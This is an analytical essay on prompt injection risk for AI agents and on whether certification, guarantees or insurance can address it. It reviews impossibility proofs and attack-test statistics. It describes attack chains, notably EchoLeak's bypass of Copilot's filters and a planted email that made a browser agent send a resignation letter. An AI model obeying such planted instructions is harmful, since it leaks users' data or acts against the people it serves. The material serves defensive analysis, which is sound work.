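# Certification or insurance for AI systems that cannot be made proof against prompt injection

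## Prompt injection and the four ways to treat a risk

Prompt injection is an attack in which text given to a language model makes it act against the wishes of its operator or user. The name dates from 2022. The attack became a practical concern once firms connected language models to mailboxes, files and payment systems, because a model with such connections, called an AI agent, can take actions as well as write. Suppliers have built many defences, but no known defence stops every attack.

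Anyone who buys or regulates these systems can therefore demand a certificate of immunity and reject every product that lacks one. Or they can accept that some attacks will succeed and decide in advance who must limit the damage, who pays for it and what an insurer will cover, as owners, governments and insurers do with floods. They can also choose not to buy the system.

### One stream of text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes a sequence of tokens, computes which token is likely to come next, adds one and repeats. An application gives the model a single sequence containing the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, and any emails or documents the task involves. The programmer Simon Willison writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that once everything is joined in one sequence, the model cannot reliably tell from an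 instruction's origin how much weight it deserves. A developer can label the outside material, but the labels are only more tokens in the same sequence.

The models are useful because they follow instructions in ordinary language, however the instructions are phrased. This weakness is hard to remove without removing that ability too.

In direct prompt injection, the attacker writes to the model directly. The *2026 NCSC AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (2026), from Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre, describes an early case in which a Stanford student typed a request that led Microsoft's Bing Chat to reveal its hidden instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts the attack in material the system reads while working, such as an email, web page or file. A job applicant might hide a line in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve the candidate for interview.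 The applicant never uses the software and only has to write something it will later process.

Agents read a lot of text written by strangers, so indirect injection matters more for them. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a good example from the company's own testing of its browser agent. An automated attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email, followed its instructions, and sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive.

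Attackers outside the laboratories have also started using prompt injection. The security firm Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments (Mascellino, 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*). A month later, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) described criminals developing tools for these attacks.

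### EchoLeak

In January 2025 researchers at Aim Security, a start-up, found a flaw they named EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant inside Word, Outlook and Microsoft's other office programs. Reddy and Gujral (2025) set out the order of events in *EchoLeak*.

The attack begins with an email from outside the organisation. The email contains no malware and reads like ordinary business correspondence addressed to the employee, but it includes instructions meant for Copilot. Nothing happens until the employee asks Copilot a question about work and Copilot, searching for relevant material, retrieves the email along with the organisation's internal documents. Copilot then follows the planted instructions. It picks out sensitive details and writes them into its answer in a form that makes the employee's own software send them to a server the attacker controls, without the employee clicking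 on anything. Because the instructions also include one not to mention the email, the answer gives no clue to their source.

Microsoft used a filter to screen incoming text for injection attempts, and other controls to remove outside links from answers and block contact with unapproved web addresses. The researchers found a way past each of these defences. The filter missed the email because it looked for text that resembled an attack on an AI system, and the email resembled a memo to a colleague.

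Microsoft attempted a fix in April, found further problems in May, and had fixed the flaw by the time Aim published on 11 June. In *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025), Aim's chief technology officer, Adir Gruss, said five months was a very long time to fix a flaw of this sort. He thought the delay was partly due to the flaw's novelty, because Microsoft had to find the right teams and explain the problem to them.

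Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known prompt injection to get data out of an AI system in commercial use. But on the day of disclosure, Willison (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, classed it as an extended version of attacks he had already seen in a dozen products. Microsoft stated that the flaw had affected no customers and found no sign that anyone had exploited it. The case is good evidence that several of a leading supplier's defences can fail together. An insurer would want to know how often that happens and what it costs, but the case provides no evidence of either.

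### The comparison with SQL injection

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, its technical director for platforms research. It argues against the assumption, held by many security engineers, that prompt injection will have a remedy like the one for SQL injection.

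SQL is the language programs use to send commands to a database. Suppose a web page asks for a surname, and the program behind it pastes whatever the visitor types into an SQL command. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead can change the command, and perhaps read or alter the whole database. Parameterised queries prevent this. The programmer writes the command in advance with a slot for the surname, and the program supplies the surname separately. The database engine treats whatever is in the slot as a value to look up, so nothing the visitor types there can become a command.

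That cure works because a database engine already handles commands and values differently, so the programmer only has to keep them apart. A language model has no such distinction to enforce, because it only predicts the next token. Researchers try to detect injected text, to train models to rank the developer's instructions above anything in a document, or to mark the document as data. These methods can make an attack harder, but David C regards them all as attempts to add a distinction to a technology that lacks one. He is most wary of filters that block known phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly, and he tells buyers to beware of any product whose seller claims to "stop" prompt injection.

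David C prefers to compare the model to a confused deputy, a program with high privileges that someone with low privileges tricks into acting on their behalf. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that a language model is "inherently confusable", so its designers should assume that injection will sometimes work and ask what an attacker could do with every tool the model controls. They can then reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack, but they cannot remove the residual risk, which remains after all chosen safeguards are in place, and somebody has to manage it. If the system cannot tolerate that risk, he concludes, it "may not be a good use case for LLMs".

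This is an expert's judgement in a blog post, and he says only that there is "a good chance" that no proper fix will ever come. Separate formal arguments try to prove that a fix is impossible. OpenAI expressed a similar view two weeks later, writing that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", though it expected steady work to reduce the real-world risk. That admission deserves some weight because OpenAI has a commercial reason to promise more, but it also deserves a little suspicion because a supplier gains if its customers come to see the remaining risk as nobody's fault.

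Unlike David C, Willison is willing to compare prompt injection to SQL injection, because in both attacks a program combines trusted and untrusted text. Their disagreement is smaller than it looks, since the attacks share this cause but only SQL injection has a fix.

SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, after years in which few websites had protected themselves. Victims included Sony Pictures, LinkedIn and the Indian government, according to The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away*. The attacks are now rare because developers adopted better habits and defaults. David C fears a similar wave of breaches as firms put language models into most of their software. A similar decline afterwards is harder to count on, because developers have no equivalent fix for prompt injection. The NCSC has since recommended measures that keep some of their value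 even when an injection succeeds. In August 2026 it urged sandboxing (running an agent in a closed-off environment), human oversight and tight access controls, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

### A city benefits office

A hypothetical city benefits office wants an agent to read residents' email, look up their case files and send replies. The setting is realistic, since the Center for Internet Security's *Prompt Injections* (2026) rates prompt injection as a likely increasing threat to US state and local governments, partly because so many of them have adopted generative AI. The office would be the deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use, and would buy the agent from a supplier.

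Willison warns against giving one agent three capabilities at once: access to private data, exposure to text from unvetted people, and a means of sending information out. This agent needs all three to do its job, because it reads private case files, anyone can email the office, and it has to send replies. Suppose a man emails about a housing payment and adds, in text a human reader would not notice, an instruction to include details from his former partner's file. If the injection works, the office's reply will give him the partner's new address.

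The office would have to investigate, suspend the service, warn residents and perhaps answer claims in court. The supplier would face an urgent repair, a contract dispute and questions from other customers about their own risk. The resident whose address leaked, unlike the office and the supplier, took no part in the purchase, and she got no discount for bearing the risk. She may never have emailed the office or known that it used an agent, and she cannot take her benefits claim to a competing office.

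NCSC-IE describes a similar hypothetical case, in which a criminal takes over a tax authority's agents. The agents issue fraudulent refunds, misclassify honest returns and leak taxpayers' data. The criminal gets in through a flaw in the software platform, so the scenario is little help in estimating how likely an injected email is to succeed. But the consequences would be similar: lost public money, months of remedial work for staff, and harm to honest taxpayers.

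### Avoid, reduce, transfer, accept

Risk managers sort responses to a risk into four types. The UK Government's *Responding to and mitigating security risks*, guidance for teams that build public digital services, calls them terminate, treat, transfer and tolerate. The more common names are avoid, reduce, transfer and accept.

Avoiding a risk means giving up the activity that creates it. ProtectUK, a British police advice service, asks whether an organisation can stop the activity or never start it. The office could do this by leaving its email to clerks. It could also avoid part of the risk by changing the service, for example by using an agent that sorts the mail but has no access to case files.

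Avoidance has official backing. *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026), joint guidance from cyber security agencies in Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, published by NCSC-NZ, recommends agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Benefits files are clearly sensitive. The guidance also suggests considering whether a repetitive process needs to exist before handing it to an agent. However, NCSC-IE fully supports public bodies using AI to provide better and faster services, and a six-week wait for an answer about her rent also harms a resident.

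Reducing a risk means making the loss less likely or less severe. A clerk might approve each reply, or the software might open only the file of the person who wrote in. Accepting a risk means knowingly living with it. The UK Government considers this sensible where likelihood and impact are both low, especially if further safeguards would cost too much, and wants the decision kept under review. Every deployment involves accepting some risk, because reduction doesn't remove all of it. At the benefits office, managers accept the remaining risk largely on behalf of other people.

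Risk transfer means moving the financial cost of a loss to another party by insurance or contract. The UK Government says that transfer "does not reduce the risk" and is often unsuitable. Insurance is extremely uncommon in government services, and a team that wants it must first talk to the Treasury.

A demand for guaranteed immunity that no product can meet leads to avoidance or transfer, even though it looks like reducing the risk to zero. If the office holds to the demand, it buys nothing, which is avoidance. That may well be the right decision, but the office ought to reach it by deciding whether to deploy, counting slower replies as a drawback of not deploying, rather than through a failed tender. If a supplier signs the guarantee anyway, the agent goes live with the same weakness, and the guarantee is useful mainly as grounds for a claim after something has gone wrong. The office has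 then transferred part of the cost to a supplier that may or may not be able to pay. Certification ordinarily means a formal statement by an assessor that a product or organisation meets a stated requirement. It can require less than immunity, and it counts as reduction where the requirement is a useful safeguard.

Insurance transfers some of the cost of a risk to the insurer. Buying a policy does not change the chance that a hidden instruction in an email to the office will work. An insurer may require safeguards before it offers cover, in which case the safeguards lower the risk and the policy covers part of the cost of what remains. The payout can fund the investigation, the lawyers and perhaps some compensation, but the former partner will still know the address.

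## What the impossibility proofs show

David C's doubts about a complete fix rest on how language models work today, so a new design could overturn them. A mathematical proof that every guardrail must fail against some prompt would be more durable, and it would mean that no supplier could ever meet a buyer's demand for immunity. Researchers published several such proofs in 2025 and 2026. The proofs differ greatly in what they establish, and the one that a US government agency announced is the weakest.

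### Gödel, Chaitin and guardrails

In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic, and simple enough for a machine to list, leaves some statements undecided. In 1974 Gregory Chaitin gave a version of this result based on the length of computer programs. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), applies Chaitin's version to guardrails, the rules and filters that decide which prompts an AI system will process.

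Chaitin's version concerns the shortest program that prints a given string of text. A very short program can print the letter "a" a million times, but a million random letters almost certainly need a program about as long as the text itself, because they have no pattern that a shorter program could use. Chaitin proved that, for large enough n, a fixed proof system cannot prove that any particular string's shortest program is longer than n bits.

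Suppose a proof system could prove, for some large n, that no program of n bits or fewer prints a particular string. Someone could then write a program that searches all possible proofs until it finds one of this kind, then prints the string. This program has to contain the proof checker, whose size is fixed, and the number n, which is short to write down (a million takes only 20 bits). For a large enough n, the whole program is much shorter than n bits, yet it prints a string that supposedly no program that short can print. So the proof system cannot contain such a proof, even though the statement is true of infinitely many strings.

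Vassilev applies this to the prompts that a policy "deems unacceptable and blocks". He defines a checker that accepts a proposed proof of a statement only if the statement is true and the proof is valid. His Theorem 2 is that, for any checker, there is a true statement about the blocked prompts for which the checker accepts no proof. This theorem covers an idealised system that accepts prompts of any length. Theorem 3 extends the result to real systems, which have a finite context window, the most text a model can take in at once. Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy.

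### The gap in Vassilev's proof

That conclusion does not follow. Vassilev illustrates the sort of truth he means with the statement that the policy forbids a particular prompt x. If a guardrail could not establish this about some harmful prompt, the prompt might well get through. But in the proof itself, T is Chaitin's statement about program length, that every algorithm that outputs x is longer than n. No guardrail has to settle that statement. A guardrail has to sort prompts into those it blocks and those it lets through, and the proof leaves open whether it can do that correctly.

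The proof also takes x from Γ, so the prompts with the unprovable property are ones the policy already blocks. For example, a filter might reject every prompt containing the word "bomb". Infinitely many of these prompts cannot be generated by a short program, but no fixed checker can prove this of any particular one beyond a certain length. Theorem 2 therefore holds for this filter. The filter still catches all of these prompts, because it only has to search for that word.

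The proof also fails on a more generous reading, in which Γ is the set of prompts the policy ought to block, some of which the guardrail misses. Vassilev's algorithm loops over every prompt in Γ up to a given length, so it needs a mechanical way to list them, and anyone with that list can use it to recognise a forbidden prompt.

The simplest counterexample to the claim that every policy can be evaded is a filter that blocks everything. It is useless, but no prompt evades it. Theorem 2 holds for this filter too, so the theorem cannot imply that claim. A sound theorem that every policy can be evaded would have to require that the system still do some useful work, and neither of Vassilev's theorems includes that requirement.

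Theorem 3 has a separate problem because a finite window holds only finitely many prompts. Vassilev therefore has to allow for the case in which programs of n bits or fewer can print every blocked prompt. He writes that T "does not hold" in that case, but he counts the theorem as satisfied because no checker can prove T. However, the theorem is supposed to provide a true statement that the checker cannot prove, and a checker that works properly never proves a false one. This case arises whenever n is comfortably larger than the longest prompt, because a program shorter than n bits can then contain any given prompt and print it. Vassilev's argument relies on letting n grow, but a finite window limits how far n can grow before T becomes false.

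He also observes that Earth does not have the resources to test every prompt that fits in a modern context window. This matters more to a buyer than the theorem does, but it is a practical limit on exhaustive testing and does not depend on Gödel's work.

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026), a follow-up, has a tidier proof but the same gap. Hasan considers a record x of one interaction with an AI system. He proves that, for large n, no fixed proof system can prove the combined statement "x complies with the policy and the shortest program for x is longer than n". He infers that no fixed verifier can certify every compliant record. But Chaitin's theorem already makes the second half of the statement unprovable, so his proof doesn't show whether compliance can be proved. If the policy forbids digits in replies, for example, a verifier can check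 any reply by reading it, however complex it is. Hasan's own remedy, attaching a proof of compliance to each output, works only if compliance can be proved.

Vassilev (2026) published the article in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May. The journal abstract no longer mentions Gödel, but NIST's June announcement centred on him. In it, Vassilev said his proof showed that a finite set of guardrails can never be "universally robust" against hostile prompts. The trade press reported this as a plain fact about products. Help Net Security, for example, wrote in *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026) that "a prompt always exists that makes the AI ignore its rules". No rebuttal seems to have appeared in print.

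The claim may still be true, since a faulty proof is not evidence against it. Vassilev advises organisations to search constantly for new attacks, update their guardrails, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly, so that an attack costs more than attackers can afford. Even without the proofs, the long record of successful attacks is reason enough to follow this advice. But a buyer should not cite Theorems 2 and 3 as proof that a guarantee is impossible, nor should a supplier use them as an excuse for failing to give one.

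### Adding a usefulness condition

Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, do include a usefulness condition. They study wrappers, defences that rewrite each prompt before the model sees it. They score each prompt by how far the model's response departs from acceptable behaviour, and count a prompt as safe if its score is below a threshold. A buyer might want a wrapper to leave safe prompts unchanged (the usefulness condition), to make every rewritten prompt safe, and to be continuous, which means that similar prompts get similar rewrites. They prove that no wrapper can do all three if the space of prompts contains both safe and unsafe prompts and is connected, so that one can move from any prompt to any other without a jump.

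If a safe prompt is changed into an unsafe one in arbitrarily small steps, the wrapper leaves it unchanged for as long as it is safe. Because the wrapper is continuous, it cannot suddenly start making large changes at the border, so it also leaves unchanged a prompt whose score is exactly at the threshold, which does not count as safe. Under further assumptions about how steeply the score rises past the border, a whole region of clearly unsafe prompts gets through as well. Without the usefulness condition the result would be false, because a wrapper could ensure safety by replacing every prompt with the same harmless one.

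The Lean proof checker has verified the proof, so the mathematics is right, but the assumptions may not fit real products. Bhatt and colleagues exclude from the theorem blocklists, classifiers that reject a prompt outright, checks on the model's output, human review, and changes to the model or its training. The Microsoft filter that missed the EchoLeak email was meant to block messages, so the theorem does not explain its failure. A supplier could not honour a guarantee based on continuous rewriting alone, but few guarantees would need to rely on that alone.

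### The department head's approval

In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) make an argument that applies more widely and needs very little mathematics. They start from contextual integrity, a theory of privacy by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. In this theory, the norms of a setting determine whether it is appropriate to pass on information. These norms cover who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind it is, and under what authority it is sent. For example, a patient's test results may go to her doctor but not to her employer. The paper extends the theory from passing on information to any action an agent might take.

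One of their examples is an email that asks for a travel refund and adds that "this request has been approved by the department head". The sentence gives the agent no instruction and has no suspicious wording for a filter to find. Whether the agent should pay depends on whether the department head really approved it.

Suppose an agent that handles employees' refund claims receives two identical emails, one making a genuine claim and the other a false one, and has no other evidence. It must pay both claims with the same probability, p. Its chance of paying the false claim is therefore p, and its chance of refusing the genuine one is 1 − p. These error rates add up to 1, so at least one must be 50% or more. An agent that pays nine times out of ten will pay 90% of the false claims and refuse 10% of the genuine ones. If it never pays, it stops all the fraud but also denies every honest employee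 a refund. Better training cannot change this, because nothing in the emails distinguishes the genuine claim from the false one.

The agent may still get far fewer than half its decisions wrong. If only one such email in a thousand is false, an agent that always pays makes one mistake in a thousand. An organisation might accept that for small refunds, at least until people learn that the sentence works.

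The theorem would apply equally to a human clerk who had only the email to go on, and even to a language model that separated instructions from data perfectly, the fix that David C thinks may never come. The approval is data that the agent has to use to do the job. A defence that stops outside text from influencing the agent's actions would block true approvals as well as false ones.

An attacker can also tell the truth about who is writing and lie about what is at stake. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian give the example of an email that asks the agent to confirm a meeting because an important client has been waiting since Monday and may take their business elsewhere. Confirming the meeting is in the user's interest if this is true, but if it is false, the attacker is appealing to that interest to manipulate the agent.

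A sensible clerk would phone the department head. An agent can do something similar by looking for the approval in the finance system, requiring a digital signature or asking its user. The two cases then no longer look alike, so the theorem no longer applies. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say that their result is conditional, and that they have not proved that every deployment contains two cases the agent cannot tell apart.

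The "always" in the paper's title depends on an informal argument that attackers can invent an unlimited variety of circumstances, while each method of verification covers only some of them. This argument is persuasive for an assistant that handles everything in a manager's inbox, and the paper's experiments, in which invented approvals often fooled current agents, support it. It is much less persuasive for an agent that only pays refunds, because its designer can list the facts that matter, such as the claimant, the amount and the approval, and arrange a check for each.

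A supplier therefore cannot honestly guarantee that an agent will act on every genuine request and no false ones if the agent cannot tell them apart. The supplier could guarantee that the agent will pay no refund without a matching approval in the finance system. This guarantee depends on the accuracy of the finance system's records, and an employee whose boss approved a trip only verbally will have to wait for her refund.

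### Programs that no checker can clear

Some agents write and run programs, and an injected instruction could lead one to write something harmful. An obvious safeguard is a checker that examines each program before it runs. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026), Tomás Pérez-Acle of the Universidad San Sebastián in Chile asks whether such a checker could sort every program correctly if it had to back each verdict with evidence that a machine can check in finite time.

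Pérez-Acle's example of a rule of the form "never do X" is that a program must never open a safe. If the program opens the safe at its thousandth step, anyone can confirm the violation by running it for a thousand steps. If it has not opened the safe by then, it might still do so at the next step, and a longer test has the same weakness.

Reading a program's code is not always enough to tell what it will do. Pérez-Acle describes a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. According to Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody has proved or refuted, there is no such number. The program is short and easy to understand, but certifying that it will never open the safe would require proving the conjecture.

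The general proof uses the same method. For any computation, a programmer can write a program that carries it out and opens the safe only if the computation finishes. The program is harmless exactly when the computation runs forever. A checker that could clear every harmless program could therefore identify every computation that never finishes. Alan Turing's work on the halting problem rules this out.

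Two other rules are even harder to check. A program must eventually answer every request, and its published output must not depend on a secret. For either rule, no checker can confirm every violation or every case of compliance. An answer that has not arrived may only be late. If a program publishes something when the secret has one value but has so far published nothing when it has the other, an observer cannot tell whether the second run has stopped or is just slow.

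Pérez-Acle also shows how to construct a safe program that a given checker cannot certify. The program uses the checker's rules to search for a certificate of its own safety, and opens the safe if it finds one. A checker that never approves an unsafe program cannot issue that certificate, so the search never ends and the safe stays shut. The program is only slightly longer than the checker.

A time limit makes the question answerable, because a checker can run the program in a closed environment until time is up. But a checker that is always right cannot be much faster than this in the worst case. An attacker can write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code and then does the opposite of what the verdict predicts, so any verdict that leaves the program time to act is wrong.

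All of these results concern the worst case. To study ordinary programs, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million at random, with 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. About 1.6% were unsafe. Among the longest programs, an 8-step test wrongly passed 30.2% of the unsafe ones, and a 32-step test wrongly passed 0.2%. A 128-step test missed no unsafe program of any length.

Pérez-Acle also tried eight checkers at eight time limits, each against a program designed to contradict it, and the results were very different. The checker that ran the program for the full time was always right. The other seven, including one that ran the program for half the time and one that searched the code for the forbidden operation, were always wrong. He points out that his random programs are not a sample of what real agents write, and an attacker does not pick programs at random. A good record on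 ordinary programs is a reason to expect few accidents, but it gives a buyer little evidence about attacks.

### Approving a limited list

A checker does not have to judge every program, though. It can approve a limited list and turn everything else away. Pérez-Acle's admission theorem sets out when this works. Let P be the set of all safe programs, and let O be the programs that the checker is obliged to admit because the organisation needs them. The checker then needs a set A that contains everything in O and nothing outside P:

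O ⊆ A ⊆ P

Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that always reaches a verdict can meet both requirements exactly when some such A is decidable, meaning that a procedure can always determine in finite time whether a program belongs to A. If the organisation insists on running every safe program, O is the same as P, A has to equal both, and no such checker exists. If it needs less, the task may be easy. He gives the deliberately trivial example of two-instruction programs that load a number and return it. A checker can recognise these programs by their form, and none of them can open the safe. Engineers already rely on checkers of this kind for code that runs in the core of an operating system, and accept that the checkers reject some safe programs.

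How much usefulness is lost this way depends on the rule and on how crude the list is. Pérez-Acle examined all 483,641 programs of up to four instructions in a small test language. Methods that never give a wrong verdict settled 98.2% of them for the rule against opening the safe, but for the secrecy rule they settled only 42.6% of the programs whose true status he could establish. In another test he used simplified machines and the crudest possible list, which admits a machine only if the forbidden operation appears nowhere in it. A crude list rejects more legitimate work as systems become more capable. This one admitted 71.9% of the safe machines with three internal states, but only 47.3% of those with five.

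The theorem also requires the forbidden operation to be a definite event, such as opening a file or sending a message. It therefore does not cover misleading a resident about her rent, and Pérez-Acle notes that his forbidden operation is not a model of harm.

### Universal and restricted guarantees

A universal guarantee covers every input and task the system might meet, while a restricted guarantee covers only a stated set of inputs or actions, under stated assumptions. *What AI Cannot Solve* (2026) makes the same distinction for the limits of computation in general, which rule out guarantees across all inputs but leave many individual cases solvable. For example, no procedure can tell whether every program will stop, but a program that prints one word and then ends clearly will.

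A buyer who requires immunity from prompt injection, for an agent that must also handle any input it receives, is asking for a universal guarantee. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's argument rules this out for any agent that has to act on claims it cannot check, and Pérez-Acle's rules it out for any checker that has to admit every safe program. In both cases, the buyer can get perfect security only by giving up some usefulness. The buyer is usually better placed than the supplier to decide how much to give up, because that is a decision about the service.

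The benefits office, for example, could require that its agent open only the case file registered to the address an email came from, and reply only to that address, whatever the email contains. Ordinary software outside the model can enforce both rules, because it can block the agent from opening a file or sending a message. The man who asks for his former partner's details then gets nothing from her file, because the file never reaches the model. If he forges her address, the reply goes to her, and he learns nothing unless he can also read her email. A supplier could reasonably sign that guarantee. It would not cover a reply that misstates a resident's own entitlement. The rules would also mean that a social worker writing on a resident's behalf had to wait for a clerk.

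## What an attack test can and cannot establish

None of the proofs shows how often prompt injection will work against a particular product. Suppliers try to estimate this rate with attack tests, in which people or programs attack the product many times and the tester counts the successes.

### How a test works

A tester starts by writing scenarios. Each has a user's request, the tools the agent may use, and material containing a hidden attack. For the benefits office, a scenario might ask the agent to answer the morning's email, with one malicious message among twenty ordinary ones. The tester also needs a success criterion, which is a definite event that counts as a successful attack, such as a reply that contains details from another resident's file. The attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that meet this criterion.

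These choices can change the rate a great deal. If the agent opens the wrong file but leaves its contents out of the reply, the attack has failed by this criterion, though another tester might count it as a success. One tester may allow a single attempt per scenario, while another allows a hundred and counts the scenario as lost if any attempt works. A static test uses the same prepared attacks on every product, while in an adaptive test the attacker studies a defence and changes the attack in response.

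A public competition in 2025 showed how much the number of attempts matters. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports that contestants made 1.8 million attacks on 22 agents. Only about 3% of the attacks worked, but within 10 to 100 attempts nearly all the agents had broken most of the rules they were supposed to follow.

### Rates published in 2026

Developers publish their results in system cards, the test reports that accompany new models. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's October 2026 results, GPT-6 Sol was 99.99% robust against direct injection and 97.13% robust against indirect injection. This means that about one in 10,000 direct attacks succeeded, compared with one in 35 indirect attacks. The indirect rate is the one that matters for an agent that reads strangers' email. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s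 GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same pattern in the August results for an earlier model.

Anthropic breaks down its rates by number of attempts. The table gives some figures from its 2026 system cards, as VentureBeat, TechFeed and the consultancy Digital Applied (2026) reported them.

| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | Attack success rate | Reported by |
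|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen | 1 | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen | 200 | 78.6% (57.1% with added safeguards) | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 200 per scenario | 2.09% | Digital Applied |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 200 per scenario | 0.41% | Digital Applied |
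| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan benchmark | 1 | 0.5% | TechFeed |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 5.5% | TechFeed |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 1 | 0.2% | TechFeed |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 2.0% | TechFeed |

The Gray Swan benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. Anthropic developed it with Gray Swan, a security firm, and the British and American governments' AI testing institutes. Opus 5 did clearly better than Opus 4.8 on this benchmark. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for a later model, Claude Opus 5.5, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test. It also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions.

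Comparisons between different tests are much less reliable. Opus 4.6 had an attack success rate of 0% on coding in February, and the newer Opus 4.8 had 2.09% in June. Opus 4.8 may have been easier to attack, or the June attacks may have been better, and we can't tell which from the two rates alone. Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total* lists results from LivePI, another benchmark for indirect injection. Opus 4.6 had the lowest rate of five models there, at 10.7%, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest, at 29.6%. Opus 4.6 has published rates of 0%, 10.7%, 17.8% and 78.6%, and a seller could truthfully quote any one of them.

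A score near zero on an old static benchmark may also mean only that its attacks are out of date. Gray Swan built one such benchmark from attacks in the 2025 competition, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview had an attack success rate of 0.1% at one attempt and still close to zero at 100, according to *Prompt Injection Robustness*. Anthropic then retired the benchmark because its models had almost no room left to improve on it. On the replacement, Mythos 5 had a rate of 2.6% after 15 attempts, as The Decoder reported. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) explains that the company's latest models had also saturated the usual tests, so it trained a model to invent new attacks.

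### The rule of three

The Decoder reported that in another test of Opus 5, attacks on a browser agent failed in all 129 scenarios. This is a very good result, but the true success rate of such attacks could still be above zero.

Suppose that every attack has the same chance p of succeeding, and that the attacks are independent, so that the result of one makes no difference to the next. The chance that all n attacks fail is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were large, a run of n failures would be a remarkable piece of luck. Statisticians commonly set the limit at luck that would occur one time in 20, and solve:

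(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

By the rule of three, if n independent trials produce no successes and n is large, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If each of the 129 browser scenarios counts as one trial, the bound is 2.3%. The true rate may be far lower, but a test of this size can't show that.

More trials give a tighter bound. With no successes in 5,835 trials, the bound is about 0.05%. The figure of 5,835 is the reported number of tests behind the certificate for ElevenLabs' voice agents under a scheme called AIUC-1. InsurTech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports more than 5,000 simulations, with scenarios that include invented facts as well as prompt injection. The tests covered 14 risk categories, so a clean pass on 5,835 injection tests is hypothetical. If the tests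 were split evenly, each category would have about 417, and a category with no failures would have a bound of about 0.7%, fourteen times higher.

The rule also requires independent trials, and in practice they often overlap. If a tester words each of 58 attack ideas in 100 ways, the total is 5,800 tests. But a product that resists one wording will probably resist most of the others, so the evidence may be worth little more than 58 independent trials, for which the bound is about 5%.

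### Repeated attempts

A low rate per attempt can still mean a high chance of an eventual breach, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If attacks succeed at a rate of 0.05%, the upper bound from the hypothetical clean pass, 1,000 attempts have about a 40% chance of producing at least one success. At 0.7%, the bound for a single category, at least one success is almost certain. Both figures assume the highest success rates consistent with the test results, so the real chances may be much smaller. But sending 1,000 emails costs almost nothing, and the benefits office would face the same odds if 1,000 people sent one each.

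The formula tends to overstate the danger when p is an average over different scenarios. From Opus 4.6's rate of 17.8% on a single attempt, it predicts a breach in more than 99% of cases after 25 attempts, but the measured rate was 78.6% even after 200. For Opus 5 on the Gray Swan benchmark, the formula predicts about 3% after 15 attempts, and the measured rate was 2.0%. This is probably because some scenarios are breached quickly while others withstand many attempts, so extra attempts often go to scenarios that would never be breached. A deployer whose use resembles one of the weak scenarios therefore faces a higher risk than the average suggests, and can't learn this from the average alone.

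### Attacks outside the tested set

Both formulas treat real attacks as if they were drawn at random from the tester's collection, but attackers can write attacks unlike any in it.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested what happens when the attacks change. They wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails, with the two emails in each pair identical except for one clause. In one email the clause claimed an authority that the user had not given, for example that company policy already allowed the assistant to reply, and in the other it was neutral. They then tested whether two filters from Meta, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, could tell the two versions apart.

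They measured this with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the filter gives a randomly chosen attack a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen harmless email. A perfect filter scores 1 and a coin toss scores 0.5. The first Prompt Guard scored 0.43 and the second 0.59. The test was hard because the filters received only the email, with no information about what the user had authorised. It shows that they are no use against false claims of this kind, though they may still catch the cruder attacks Meta trained them to detect.

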